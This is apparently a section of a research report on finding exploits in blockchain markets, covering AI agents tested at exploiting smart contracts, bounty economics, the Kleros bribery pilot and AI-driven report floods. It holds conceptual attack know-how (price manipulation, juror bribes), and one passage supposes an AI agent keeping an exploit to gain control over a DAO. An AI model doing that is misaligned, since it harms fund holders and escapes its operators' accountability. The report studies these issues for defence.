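Removing the attackers' steps hardly affected detection but almost eliminated successful attacks, so finding a flaw and exploiting it depend on different knowledge in this system.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence about what GPT-5 can do unaided. SCONE-bench draws on the same public collection of attacks, DeFiHackLabs, and its agents exploited half of the contracts they were given without such a library. Those agents could keep testing and revising for an hour, whereas EvoPoC stopped after five rounds.

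The main result also gives little evidence about new kinds of attack. Liang and colleagues kept the 88 attacks out of the library, but similar attacks in it could still have supplied the necessary steps. They list only four of the 88 as later than GPT-5's training data. EvoPoC reproduced all four with the library and none without it, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

EvoPoC reported 21 new flaws in live projects, and developers fixed or acknowledged 16 of them. One was in a contract that takes deposits of a token and issues claims that holders can later exchange for the token. Some tokens charge a fee on every transfer. If the fee is 10 percent and someone deposits 100 tokens, only 90 arrive, but the contract issues claims to 100. After enough deposits, it cannot pay everyone back. The token and the deposit contract each follow a consistent rule, so people can see the flaw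 only by considering the two together.

Liang and colleagues say the fixes helped secure $70.6 million, but this is the total amount the affected projects held. Most of the flaws were less serious than that figure suggests. Only 2 of the 16 were high severity, and all 16 together earned $2,900 in bounties.

### How much do detection tools miss?

Wu and colleagues examined flaws of economic logic on a larger scale. They collected 276 attacks from October 2020 to March 2026, with total losses of about $524 million, and 91 similar flaws from audits. Security researchers often call such attacks price manipulation, but Wu and colleagues argue that a strange price is usually only the visible result. They classify attacks by the assumption that failed, and divide them into four groups:

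- The contract relies on a price that is out of date or that an attacker can move, as in the lending example.
- The contract miscalculates what it owns or what it owes to each user.
- Something changes an exchange pool's balances outside its normal rules, so its records or prices become wrong.
- The contract completes a transaction without limiting how bad the result can be, or before earlier changes have taken effect.

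The classification matters because a tool that looks for sudden price changes can miss the other failures. For example, an attacker may inflate the value of a deposit inside a lending contract and borrow against it without making any unusual trade on an exchange.

Wu and colleagues ran five detection tools on the whole collection and took the results of two others from earlier publications. Of the five, SmartCat did best, detecting 139 of the 276 attacks (50.4 percent). But SmartCat mainly analyzes the contract an attacker writes for the attack, so it would be little use to a designer before launch.

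GPTScan, which examines the target's own code, detected 134 attacks but raised false alarms on 54 of 441 established applications. A hand-written filter first selects functions by their names and by keywords in their code, and a language model, GPT-4o in this test, then examines them. In one case, the function that read a manipulable price did not match the filter, so the language model was never given it. A list written in advance had again limited the search, although the language model might have recognized the flaw.

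These results come from older tools, not current agents. None of the seven was a general-purpose agent that could write an attack, run it and revise it.

The one direct clue about how newer agents handle economic logic comes from the updated SCONE-bench, where Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit a target named "makina". The target appears to be based on the $5.1 million attack on Makina in January 2026, which Wu and colleagues include among the largest recent attacks of this kind. One case cannot establish a success rate, but it suggests that flaws in economic logic remain harder for agents and that the strongest models can exploit at least some of them.

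### What a copied blockchain leaves out

A copied blockchain contains the contracts but not the people who use them. On a copy of UMA's voting system, testers can check whether the code counts votes correctly or lets someone vote twice with the same tokens. But to learn whether bribery would work, they have to add simulated voters.

Checking the attacker's balance also misses some exploits. In the bag-holder example, a proposer pays to push through a $1 million contract for useless consulting. If the DAO pays out weeks later, the proposer's balance will fall during the test, and SCONE-bench's rule would count the attack as a failure. For a decision market, testers would need to track payments until they are complete and count benefits the proposer receives elsewhere. They would also need to check whether the market had approved a harmful proposal, since an honest trader's balance can rise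 too.

Xiao and colleagues excluded attacks that used social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or information) or stolen private keys (the secret codes that control accounts). These attacks cause large losses. CryptoPotato's *AI Coding Agents Have Made All DeFi Unsafe, Security Expert Says* cites OpenZeppelin's figure of more than $3.4 billion in thefts from crypto companies in 2025. OpenZeppelin attributed most of it to compromised credentials, operational failures and code released between audits. Wu and colleagues put losses from smart-contract incidents that year at about $611 million, or 18 percent of OpenZeppelin's total, though the two sources may count incidents differently.

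Cheap agents could help check code released between audits, because developers can rerun them after each update. They would have been less help to Drift Protocol, which lost $285 million in April 2026 after what experts described as months of social engineering. A designer testing for that kind of attack has to include the people who hold the keys, for example by hiring a red team to try to deceive them.

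## When does paying for exploits make finders search and report?

The agents in those tests searched because researchers told them to. An exploit bounty has to give strangers a reason to search, and then a reason to report what they find instead of using it. A bounty is therefore itself an incentive mechanism, and it can fail at either step.

### Who bothers to search

*Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* (2023) models the first step as a contest, and *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) develops the model further. An organizer invites $n$ people to look for a flaw and offers a prize $V$. Each person knows how much time and income they would lose by searching, but not how much the others would lose. Anyone who searches finds the flaw with probability $q$. If several people find it, one of them, chosen at random, gets the prize.

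People search only if their cost is below a threshold. To find it in a simple case, suppose the organizer invites two people and offers $10,000. Anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw, and costs are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $10,000. Call the threshold $c$. The other person then searches with probability $c/10{,}000$, and if they do, you get the prize only half the time. Your expected reward is

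$$10{,}000\left(1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c}{10{,}000}\right) = 10{,}000 - \frac{c}{2}.$$

Someone whose cost is at the threshold neither gains nor loses by searching, so $c = 10{,}000 - c/2$, which gives a threshold of $6,667. Each person searches with probability two-thirds, so the chance that at least one of them searches is $1 - (1/3)^2$, or 89 percent. In the other 11 percent of cases, neither searches, and a flaw that either could have found stays hidden.

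The general condition has the same form:

$$c^* = V \cdot \frac{1-(1-qF(c^*))^n}{nF(c^*)}$$

Here $F(c^*)$ is the probability that a person's cost is below the threshold $c^*$. The fraction is the chance that somebody finds the flaw divided by the expected number of searchers, because all searchers are equally likely to win.

Inviting more people does not always solve the problem. As the crowd grows, each person is less likely to win, so the threshold falls. If searching costs everyone at least some minimum amount, the expected number of searchers levels off. The table shows Gersbach and colleagues' results for a flaw that each searcher has a 50% chance of finding, scaled to a $10,000 prize.

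| People invited | Chance of discovery, costs from $0 to $10,000 | Chance of discovery, costs from $2,500 to $12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 48% |
| 100 | 99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

In the last column, an unlimited crowd produces only 3.2 searchers on average. Nobody coordinates the crowd, so about 4 percent of the time nobody searches, and another 16 percent of the time everyone who searches misses the flaw. Doubling the prize would raise the average to 7.8 searchers and the chance of discovery to 98 percent. Once the crowd is large, a bigger prize raises the chance of discovery much more than further publicity does.

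Inviting more people can lower the chance of discovery. In the two-person example, a prize of $19,990 makes it almost certain that someone searches. Adding a third person lowers the threshold to $8,136 and the chance of discovery from 99.99 to 99.35 percent. A fourth lowers the chance to 99.23 percent, but it rises again as more people are added.

The loss is less than two percentage points in both published examples, and it occurs only when the flaw is easy to find. If costs are spread evenly from zero, Gersbach and colleagues' formula implies that inviting extra people can do harm only when a single searcher has more than about a 70 percent chance of success. An exploit nobody has thought of is probably much harder to find than that, so a designer looking for one has little reason to limit invitations.

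### Paid experts and planted flaws

A designer can also pay an expert to search regardless of what the crowd does. This discourages the crowd, because the expert may win the prize. In the first example, adding an expert who finds the flaw half the time lowers the others' cost threshold for searching from $6,667 to $5,625, and the chance of discovery rises only from 88.9 to 90.4 percent. An expert who finds it 20 percent of the time leaves the chance at 88.9 percent, so the designer gains nothing from the fee. An expert raises the chance of discovery more when the crowd is unlikely to find the flaw, because there is less successful searching to discourage.

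Another way to attract searchers is to plant a flaw and offer a prize for finding it. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) gives an example with two potential searchers and a 50 percent chance that a real flaw exists. If it does, a searcher has a 50 percent chance of finding it. Costs again run from zero to $10,000, and the designer has $5,000 for prizes.

If the whole $5,000 is for the real flaw, only people with costs below about $1,200 search, and they have a 12 percent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Now suppose the designer offers $3,400 for the real flaw and $1,600 for a planted one that every searcher will find. The threshold rises to about $2,200 and the chance of finding the real flaw to 21 percent. The prize for the planted flaw attracts people because they know that the flaw exists and is easy to find. (The paper's own split, about $2,900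 and $2,100, attracts slightly more searching than is optimal.)

One planted flaw is enough, because money spent on a second, harder one would attract more searchers if it were added to the reward for the easiest. The designer must be able to prove that the flaw was planted, for example by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the altered code beforehand. The commitment keeps the code hidden, and the designer can reveal the code later but can't change it.

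The model assumes that anyone who searches has some chance of finding any given flaw. In a real market, someone who finds a planted coding error may never think about bribing voters. The designer would need to plant the kind of flaw they want people to look for, which is hard when nobody knows about that kind of exploit.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied how real finders respond to larger rewards. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Over the next six months, it received an average of three more such flaws per month than in the previous year and a half. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 per month. There was no significant increase in two other Google programs, where rewards had not changed.

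The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a small group of them was unusually productive. This fits the contest model, in which a larger prize attracts people whose time is worth more. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are hobbyists or people who come across flaws by chance, and that higher rewards hardly affect them.

The response also varied with the type of flaw. The average payment for flaws rated high or critical more than tripled, but Google received only 55 percent more of them. Some of the productive newcomers may also have switched from other companies' bounties, in which case some of the reports Google gained would otherwise have gone to those companies.

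### Why a finder might not report

Once someone has found an exploit, what they spent on searching no longer matters. A finder who cares only about money will report it if

$$B > sW - D,$$

where $B$ is the bounty, $W$ is what the exploit could take, $s$ is the chance of keeping the proceeds and $D$ is the expected cost of penalties. Suppose that the bounty is $1 million and the exploit could take $10 million. The finder has a 30 percent chance of keeping the money and expects penalties worth $1.5 million. Using the exploit is then worth $0.3 \times 10 - 1.5 = 1.5$ million dollars on average, so the finder does not report.

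The designer could raise the bounty above $1.5 million or make the proceeds harder to keep. If delays on large withdrawals cut the chance of keeping the money to 20 percent, using the exploit would be worth only $500,000, and the original bounty would be enough.

A finder may also doubt that the bounty will be paid. In *Enter the Hydra*, Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2018) note that finders fear revealing an exploit and getting nothing, while companies do not want to pay before seeing it. If the finder in the example thinks there is a 60 percent chance of payment, the $1 million bounty is worth only $600,000 to them. The finder could also sell the exploit, and Breidenbach and colleagues cite evidence that gray-market prices for critical flaws can be 10 to 100 times the bounty.

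Many finders report exploits even when using them could be worth more than the bounty. Tanium's *Why bug bounty hunters are earning huge payouts* describes Gerhard Wagner, who received $2 million for reporting a flaw in a system that moves cryptocurrency between the Polygon blockchain and others. An attacker could have taken up to $224 million at once, and perhaps $850 million by repeating the attack. Leaving penalties aside, even a 1 percent chance of keeping $224 million would have been worth more than the bounty, so penalties or principles presumably mattered a lot in his decision to report. But Wagner had started hunting for bounties after seeing how fast cryptocurrency payouts were growing, which suggests that money can motivate people to search even if it isn't why they report what they find.

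Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, represent such principles as an additional gain or loss that varies from person to person and may change over a person's life. One finder they quote is more likely to report now that money is not a worry, but 10 or 15 years earlier would have "taken every dollar I could get".

Park and Park's own model concerns which systems people choose to examine. Hiding how a system works makes it harder for everyone to examine, but people who intend to exploit flaws usually have more to gain, so they are more willing to make the effort. Park and Park prove that with enough potential hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaw found first by someone who will exploit it. The proof requires that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems without any effort. Under those conditions, a designer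 who keeps a market's code secret will mostly drive away the people who would have reported its flaws. Platform rules that burden only people who report flaws can have a similar effect. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) analyze such rules in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*.

A bounty can also help without changing anyone's mind about reporting. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a race to find the same flaws between hackers who always report and hackers who always exploit. In the model, a larger bounty makes the hackers who report search harder and find flaws first more often. The benefit is smaller if the two groups find different flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the research organization RAND in which the chance that someone else would find the same flaw was under 1 percent within 90 days, but about 40 percent over 14 years.

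### Paying for part of an exploit

A bounty that competes with a working exploit has to be large. The Hydra framework, which Breidenbach and colleagues developed for smart contracts, tries to buy flaws before anyone can use them:

1. Several programmers write the same contract independently, preferably in different programming languages. Each version is called a head.
2. Every transaction runs through all the heads.
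3. If the heads agree on the result, the transaction goes ahead.
4. If they disagree, the contract cancels the transaction, automatically pays a bounty to whoever exposed the disagreement, and goes into an emergency mode in which users can recover their money.

Someone who finds a flaw in one head cannot steal anything with it. They can claim the bounty now, or keep looking for an input that fools every head in the same way. If they wait, somebody else may claim first. The incentive to claim depends on the exploit gap, $g$:

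$$g = \frac{\text{chance that an input breaks at least one head}}{\text{chance that it breaks all of them}}$$

A finder who works as fast as all the honest finders combined has a $1/(g+1)$ chance of completing the full exploit in time, so claiming the bounty pays better if $B > W/(g+1)$.

Suppose there are three heads, and an input has a 10 percent chance of breaking each one, independently of the others. Then $g = (1 - 0.9^3)/0.1^3 = 271$. If the contract holds $10 million, waiting is worth about $37,000, so a $40,000 bounty would be enough.

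Programmers often make the same mistakes, so the heads will not be fully independent. Even so, Breidenbach and colleagues calculate an average gap of 4,400 for three versions of a program in an older NASA experiment. They also wrote three heads for each of two contracts and found several bugs in every head, but none that affected all three.

On a public blockchain, a finder who is holding back a flaw can see when an honest finder files a claim, then pay for priority and file their own claim first, so they lose nothing by waiting. To prevent this, Hydra disguises a claim as an ordinary payment to a new address, and the finder later proves that the payment was a claim. Each claim also requires a deposit, so that nobody can afford to keep filing claims just in case. For a $100,000 bounty contested over a week, a deposit of $278 per claim would be enough.

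Hydra fails when every head has the same flaw, which can happen if the heads share a library or follow a flawed specification. Three correct versions of SchellingCoin would all count the bribed votes, and three versions of the lending contract in the previous section would all accept the inflated price. When the heads agree on the wrong result, the contract detects no problem and pays no bounty. The finder must again compare any ordinary bounty with the full value of the exploit.

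Breidenbach and colleagues judged that Hydra would probably have prevented six of nine well-known contract failures. But it would have only partly addressed the two largest, which accounted for $480 million of the $632 million affected.

The emergency mode could itself be exploited in a prediction market. A trader whose contracts are about to become worthless could stop the market by finding any input on which the heads disagree, then get their stake back and collect the bounty. Breidenbach and colleagues accept interruptions because most smart contracts can stop without much harm. A market would have to freeze its positions and settle them later instead of refunding everyone.

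### When the finders are AI agents

AI agents make searching cheaper. *BountyBench* (2025) compares the cost of running an agent with the bounties its finds would have earned. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) treats Google's recent changes to its Android and Chrome rewards as a sign that buyers are already adjusting to cheaper discovery. In the contest model, lower search costs make discovery much more likely. If the cheapest search in the earlier table cost $500 instead of $2,500, an unlimited crowd would find the flaw more than 99.9 percent of the time.

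But that result assumes that each searcher has an independent chance of success. If everyone runs the same agent, they may all find the flaw or all miss it. In the extreme case, the chance of discovery stays at 50 percent however many people search. The bounty could still attract 1,000 searchers if each run costs $5, because the expected prize is $5,000.

Real agents probably fall in between, since those in Peng and colleagues' test agreed on some flaws but not others. A designer therefore has a reason to pay for searches with different models and methods, even if some are less capable.

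The chance that someone else will find the same flaw can also lead a finder to report it. Suppose the finder with the $10 million exploit needs time to prepare the attack, and someone else has an even chance of getting the flaw fixed first. Waiting to attack is then worth $750,000 instead of $1.5 million, so the finder does better by claiming the $1 million bounty immediately.

However, usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. If ten people's agents find the same flaw on the same day, nine of those people have a working exploit but no bounty to claim. Until the designer fixes the flaw, using it is still worth $1.5 million to each of them. The designer can reduce this danger by pausing the contract after the first valid report, as Hydra does automatically.

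Paying later reporters too would give them a reason to be honest, but Gersbach and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total payout, a single prize attracts the most searching. One person could also collect several payments by submitting the same report under different names.

An agent that only earns money for its owner faces the same reporting condition as a human finder. An agent with other aims might value an exploit for what it makes possible, such as control over a DAO's decisions, and value money only if it helps with that. In Park and Park's terms, the additional gain or loss could outweigh any bounty. However, an agent trained to be honest might report without a bounty. The threat of fines or prison falls on the agent's operator, if anyone can identify them, and may not affect the agent's choices.

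Google's data cannot show how agents would respond to larger bounties, because the main analysis ends in 2024, before AI tools for finding flaws became common. If an agent does not care about money, raising the bounty from $1 million to $5 million will not persuade it to report. The larger bounty could still attract others who find the same exploit first, but only if they are capable of finding it.

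## What have exploit bounties found, and what do their rules exclude?

Even a generous bounty finds only what its rules pay for, and most blockchain bounties pay for flaws in code. But in 2018 Kleros, a company that settles disputes with paid online juries, invited the public to defeat its mechanism by almost any means, including bribery.

### Smuggling a cat past a jury

The pilot, Doges on Trial, asked the public to build a list of "doges" (internet memes of Shiba Inu dogs) and keep everything else off it. Kleros' *Dispute Revolution*, a handbook from 2020, describes the process:

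1. Anyone can submit an image with a deposit of 0.06 ether, worth about $15 at the time.
2. For 24 hours, anyone can challenge the image by putting down the same deposit. If nobody does, the image joins the list.
3. If somebody does, Kleros randomly draws three jurors, who vote on whether the image shows a doge. To be eligible, people stake Kleros's token, PNK, and a larger stake gives a better chance of selection.
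4. The case can go through up to five appeals, each with a jury about twice as large as the last.
5. Jurors who vote for the side that finally wins earn fees and share the deposits of those who voted against it.

People who submitted accepted doges would share a million dogecoin. According to CoinDesk's *Plz No Cat* (2018), anyone who got a cat onto the list would earn 2 ether and a collectible digital cat. Kleros later raised the reward to 50 ether.

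By late October, people had submitted 1,035 images and challenged 135 of them, and jurors had cast 905 votes. Only 49 addresses had staked tokens, and the largest staker in a voting session typically held about a third of the total. Anyone with a majority could probably have won any case by appealing often enough.

### Bribes that most jurors refused

Some attackers wrote a bribe into the image. Tristan Roberts posted a cat picture containing an offer of 0.3 ether to jurors, but told CoinDesk that the bribes would have cost more than the reward. If each juror wanted 0.3 ether, for example, bribing a majority of a 15-person jury would cost 2.4 ether. The jurors also had no guarantee that an anonymous attacker would pay.

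Other attackers used smart contracts to guarantee P + epsilon bribes, which pay jurors for a false vote only if the attack fails. Appeals make this attack more expensive. Suppose that a round has $M$ jurors, each with a deposit of $d$. Everyone but you takes the bribe, and a later jury overturns the result. You collect the other jurors' deposits, whereas by taking the bribe you would have lost your own. Ignoring fees, the attacker therefore has to promise you more than

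$$(M-1)d + d = Md.$$

The attacker has to promise every juror the same amount, about $M^2 d$ in total. That is 9 deposits for a jury of 3, 225 for 15 jurors and about 16,000 for 127.

One attacker avoided most of this cost by offering to pay only in whichever round turned out to be the last. The case went through all five appeals, so the sixth jury knew its decision was final. Accepting the bribe was the only choice that carried no risk of loss for those jurors, but they still voted 98 to 24 against the cat.

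Attackers also offered guaranteed bribes in the first two rounds of six other cases. One cat won both rounds, but a community member appealed to a third jury, which was offered no bribe and rejected the cat 14–0. Only 33 of the 163 votes covered by a guaranteed bribe (20 percent) favored the attackers.

Kleros calculates that this result would be extremely unlikely if people willing to take the bribe held half the tokens. But the calculation treats each vote as a separate random draw, even though many votes came from the same few people. Ten jurors voted at least twice in these cases, and eight of them always voted the same way. Kleros acknowledges that the last round was more like a census of the pilot's jurors than a random draw.

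The handbook suggests several reasons why jurors refused the bribe. Many wanted the project to succeed. The bribe was hard to understand, and the attacker's contract might have contained a trick. Several jurors said the bribes were too small.

Kleros juries have since decided cases with much more at stake. In one, jurors settled a prediction market on the 2020 US presidential election, with payouts of more than $2.5 million, according to Kleros. UMA's token votes rely on similar incentives (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). The pilot is good evidence that real voters may turn down a bribe that, in theory, they should take, but it is weak evidence about large bribes or about voters with no loyalty to the project.

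### The cat nobody challenged

By February 2019, an attacker had got one image that was indisputably a cat onto the list without bribing anyone. Nobody challenged the image in time, so no jury voted on it.

William George, a researcher at Kleros, analyzes this weakness in *The Challenger's Dilemma*. In the simplest case of the model, checking an image costs a challenger $e$ in time and effort, and catching a forbidden one earns $C$. If a share $u$ of all images are forbidden, checking is worthwhile only if

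$$uC > e, \quad \text{or} \quad u > e/C.$$

In the pilot, $C$ was 0.03 ether, or about $7. If checking an image takes 7 cents' worth of time, at least 1 percent of images have to be forbidden for anyone to have a reason to check. If attackers gave up completely, challengers would stop checking and attacks would start to work again.

The model does not explain this failure, though, because the cat got onto the list after the deadline for earning dogecoin, when a larger share of submissions were cats and checking should have been more profitable. George suggests that participants had lost enthusiasm. A simulation with challengers who never lose interest would have missed this. Kleros planned for future versions to let people challenge images already on the list, so that an oversight would no longer be permanent.

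Another attacker prevented challengers from checking submissions. Kleros recorded only a cryptographic fingerprint of each image on the blockchain and stored the image elsewhere, so the attacker submitted a batch of fingerprints and withheld the images. Suppose such a batch contains nine doges and one cat. If challengers dispute all ten and the attacker then releases the images, the challengers win 0.03 ether on the cat and lose 0.06 on each doge, a net loss of 0.51 ether. If they dispute none, the cat is accepted. Kleros blocked the attack by accepting images only at the moment of submission, but this depended on a server that Kleros controlled.

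Submitters also exploited the wording of the question by entering portraits of the rulers of Venice, who were called doges too. One jury rejected such a portrait 3–0, but another portrait, with an explanation written on it, won 3–0 and then 7–0 on appeal. Submitters could therefore persuade jurors through what they put in the image.

The pilot found weaknesses in so many places because it paid for a result, a cat on the list, and placed few restrictions on the method. But somebody had to decide whether an attacker had earned the reward. LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge* describes a submitter called Ricky, who got a picture of an animal onto the list and then produced other photographs to show that it was a cat. Kleros refused to pay the 50 ether because the picture did not "clearly display" a cat. Both sides agreed to let Kleros jurors decide, and the jurors sided with Kleros.

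LexDAO objects that these jurors held Kleros's own token and so had an interest in the outcome. A designer who offers a reward for defeating a mechanism should therefore choose an independent judge in advance.

### What ordinary bounties leave out

Immunefi hosts bounties for cryptocurrency projects. Its *Common Vulnerability Exclusion List* recommends exclusions that each project can change, and its severity scale and general rules add further limits. The table shows how these defaults apply to the channels for exploits. An oracle here is a service that supplies a contract with outside information, such as a price.

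| Channel | Default treatment |
|---|---|
| Trading | Pays for manipulating a price that a contract relies on, including with flash loans, but not for the effects of a lack of liquidity |
| Reporting | Excludes false data from an outside oracle, unless someone manipulated the oracle |
| Altering the event | Not mentioned, but may count as false data from an oracle |
| Influencing the judge | Excludes phishing and other social engineering of staff and customers |
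| Wording the proposal | Not mentioned |
| Side payments | Probably excluded as "basic economic and governance attacks" |
| Threats | Not mentioned as an exploit, and finders may not make them |
| False identities | Excluded |
| Code | Pays for flaws that allow theft, freeze funds or change the result of a vote, among others |

Some entries involve interpretation because Immunefi does not define "basic economic and governance attacks". Its only example is a 51 percent attack, in which someone controls a majority of the votes or computing power.

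Immunefi classes manipulation of a governance vote as critical if the result deviates from the "voted outcome". A flaw that made the contract count 40 votes as 60 would qualify. Bribing 20 voters probably would not, because the contract would count their votes correctly. The P + epsilon attack also leaves the count accurate, so it probably would not qualify either.

The lending exploit described earlier, in which a borrower inflates a token's price with a flash loan, would qualify under the exception for manipulated oracles. The five ways of passing a bad proposal in a futarchy would be much harder to submit for a bounty, because a proposer who hides the details of a plan or threatens to withdraw a service has not caused any contract to malfunction.

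Immunefi's list does not explain the exclusions, but some reasons are easy to infer. Projects already know that a person who buys most of the tokens can control a vote, so paying for that observation would waste money. They also can't remove the problem with a small change to their code. And while a finder can prove a theft on a copy of the blockchain, they can't use the copy to show that bribing voters would work, because it has no voters.

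Lack of money is another reason for excluding these attacks. OpenZeppelin, which also publishes free contract code that many other projects use, excludes the same basic economic and governance attacks from its bounty. In *Scope Bug Bounty Rules*, a thread on the company's forum, a user proposed a separate research bounty for economic attacks. OpenZeppelin agreed that the problems were crucial and that somebody should fund the research, but said it could not afford to. The user then suggested that projects with a lot of money protected by OpenZeppelin's code donate a small percentage. Such a fund is hard to raise because it would help everyone who uses the code, including projects that never contribute.

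### Why finders may not test on the live system

Immunefi's *Rules* forbid finders from testing whether a bribe works by offering one to real voters. Anyone who tests an exploit on a live blockchain or a public test network faces an immediate and permanent ban. The default rules also exclude damage from an attack the finder has already carried out.

These bans make sense for most exploits, since a live test can lose other people's money and show anyone watching the blockchain how the exploit works. But because the rules also require proof, a finder has no good way to report an exploit that depends on how people react. For example, a finder can calculate the cost of a bribe but can't test whether anyone would take it.

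Kleros avoided this problem by letting people attack a separate mechanism that had real jurors but little money at stake. A prediction-market designer could do the same with a small market whose traders and voters know that attacks are allowed. The designer could pay anyone who gets the market to settle falsely, and permit bribes, false accounts and misleading arguments. Attackers might still save their best exploits for the main market, so the reward would need to be large enough to compete with what they could gain there.

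Ordinary bounties pay for some flaws of this kind. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague of the bounty platform HackerOne cites a refund process that someone can abuse and an approval that someone can bypass. The software may work as its developers intended, but the business process still gives money away. In a HackerOne survey, 72 percent of researchers named such business-logic flaws as their fastest-growing category.

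The published totals mostly show how well bounties find flaws in code. Immunefi counts 7,695 confirmed reports, of which 1,143 concerned critical flaws in blockchains or smart contracts. These figures do not separate coding errors from flaws in economic logic.

### The flood of reports in 2026

AI has also made reports much easier to write. According to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026), Immunefi received 136 percent more submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. HackenProof, another cryptocurrency platform, averaged about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. HackenProof and HackerOne trace the surge to February, when more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

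Platforms responded by using AI to sort the reports. HackenProof said in October that AI handled 70 percent of submissions without human help. Immunefi introduced a tool that warns researchers about duplicates before they submit. HackerOne began verifying researchers' identities and using AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates.

*Agents vs. agents* (2026) describes how the software company Elastic assesses reports of flaws. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, and an engineer typically needs 30 to 60 minutes to assess one. Now a language model analyzes each report first, and a second review challenges its conclusions. If the claim is worth testing, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine. This costs about $2 per report, and a person makes the final decision.

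On 764 reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with human engineers 85 percent of the time. That figure may be too high, because Elastic tuned the rules on its full collection of more than 3,300 reports, which apparently includes the 764. Average agreement is also a poor measure of performance on rare cases. If three-quarters of reports were invalid, a system that rejected everything would agree with the engineers 75 percent of the time while missing every real flaw. To judge how the system would handle an unfamiliar exploit, a designer would need to know how often it rejects valid reports that resemble nothing in its collection.

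Some projects have instead made reporting more expensive. Firedancer, which makes software for running the Solana blockchain, began requiring researchers to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if it turns out to be a duplicate. If a SOL costs $100 and the bounty is $50,000, submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 0.2 percent. The requirement hardly affects someone with a working exploit, but submitting a thousand guesses would cost $100,000. It could also deter someone who has found an unusual incentive flaw but expects the project to call it out of scope.

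Node.js, a widely used software project, requires people who submit reports to have a minimum reputation score, although newcomers can still submit a few. Others have stopped paying, at least for now. According to Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026), the software project curl ended its bounty in January and Intel stopped paying cash rewards in September. In October Google paused its bounty for open-source software, saying that automated reports had surged and the vast majority were invalid.

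### More reports and wider coverage

Part of the increase in reports comes from real flaws. According to Kommersant, researchers submitted 18,400 reports to the Russian platform Standoff in the first nine months of 2026, 126 percent more than in all of 2025. The platform accepted 4,700, up from 3,200 in the same months of 2025, and the number of confirmed high-severity and critical flaws rose by 68 percent. But based on these figures, the share of reports accepted fell from at least 39 percent to about 26 percent.

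The effect was weaker at Brazil's BugHunt. Exame's *Número de hackers ativos mais que dobra com IA, diz BugHunt* (2026) reports that the number of active researchers rose by 115 percent in a year. Total payments rose by 22.6 percent and the average reward by 17 percent, so the number of rewards rose by only about 5 percent. Invalid reports almost doubled and spam more than tripled.

More confirmed flaws do not necessarily mean more kinds of flaw. Sprague told Help Net Security that extra models may not add the variety that extra people do, especially if the models learned from similar data and examine the same targets. She considers AI good at finding familiar flaws but less reliable at finding flaws in business logic. HackerOne makes its money from human researchers, so it has an interest in this view, but there is some independent support for it because agents missed profitable price attacks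 in earlier tests.

AI may also widen the search indirectly by making familiar flaws less profitable to look for. In HackerOne's survey, 68 percent of researchers said AI had pushed them toward more complex flaws with higher bounties. But a bounty that excludes bribery gives them no reason to look for bribes. Designers can count confirmed reports by channel to see where researchers have been searching, but a lack of reports in an excluded channel is not evidence that it is safe.

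### Whether repairs keep up

Automatic sorting seems to have kept the number of reports people must read manageable. If AI handles 70 percent of HackenProof's 6,100 monthly reports, people must read about 1,800, fewer than the roughly 2,500 that arrived in December.

The platforms' figures mostly count reports of flaws rather than repairs. Alexander Kolesov, who runs penetration testing at the Russian security company Innostage, told Kommersant that the growth in reports correlates poorly with the number of flaws that people actually find and fix. More reporting has also not been enough to reduce the number of attacks. Immunefi counted 207 hacks of cryptocurrency projects in the first half of 2026, the most on record, with losses of about $972 million, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). This does not show that bounties failed, because attackers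 have access to AI too.

Flaws in incentives are likely to take longer to fix than most coding errors. A developer can often correct a faulty calculation in a few lines and rerun the exploit to check the repair. To fix the flaw that let a cat image go unchallenged, Kleros had to give people a new way to remove images from the list, and that power could itself be abused.

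## How can testers estimate what the search has missed?

A record of which exploits a search found, and how often it found each one, can help testers estimate what it missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species in a forest they have not yet seen, and testers have borrowed several of their methods.

### Exploits that turned up only once

Suppose that a search makes 10,000 attempts against a simulated market. It finds some exploits hundreds of times, and six of them exactly once. The Good-Turing estimator puts the chance that the next attempt finds a new exploit at

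$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{6}{10{,}000} = 0.0006,$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts and $f_1$ is the number of exploits seen exactly once. To see why, pick any of the 10,000 attempts and ask whether it found an exploit that the other 9,999 did not. This is true of exactly six attempts. If the attempts are independent and the searcher does not change, the next one has about the same chance of finding something that no other attempt has found.

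Alan Turing developed the formula while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for it, but Good later forgot the details.

The estimated chance of meeting a new bug is slightly too high on average. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3 percent and the true chance was 27.7 percent. They call the estimate an upper bound for this reason, but it was below the true chance in 47 percent of the simulated samples. A tester who needs a real upper bound has to add a margin for random variation.

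The estimate also does not measure how many exploits are left. A chance of 0.0006 could come from one exploit, or from 600 exploits that each have a one-in-a-million chance of being found.

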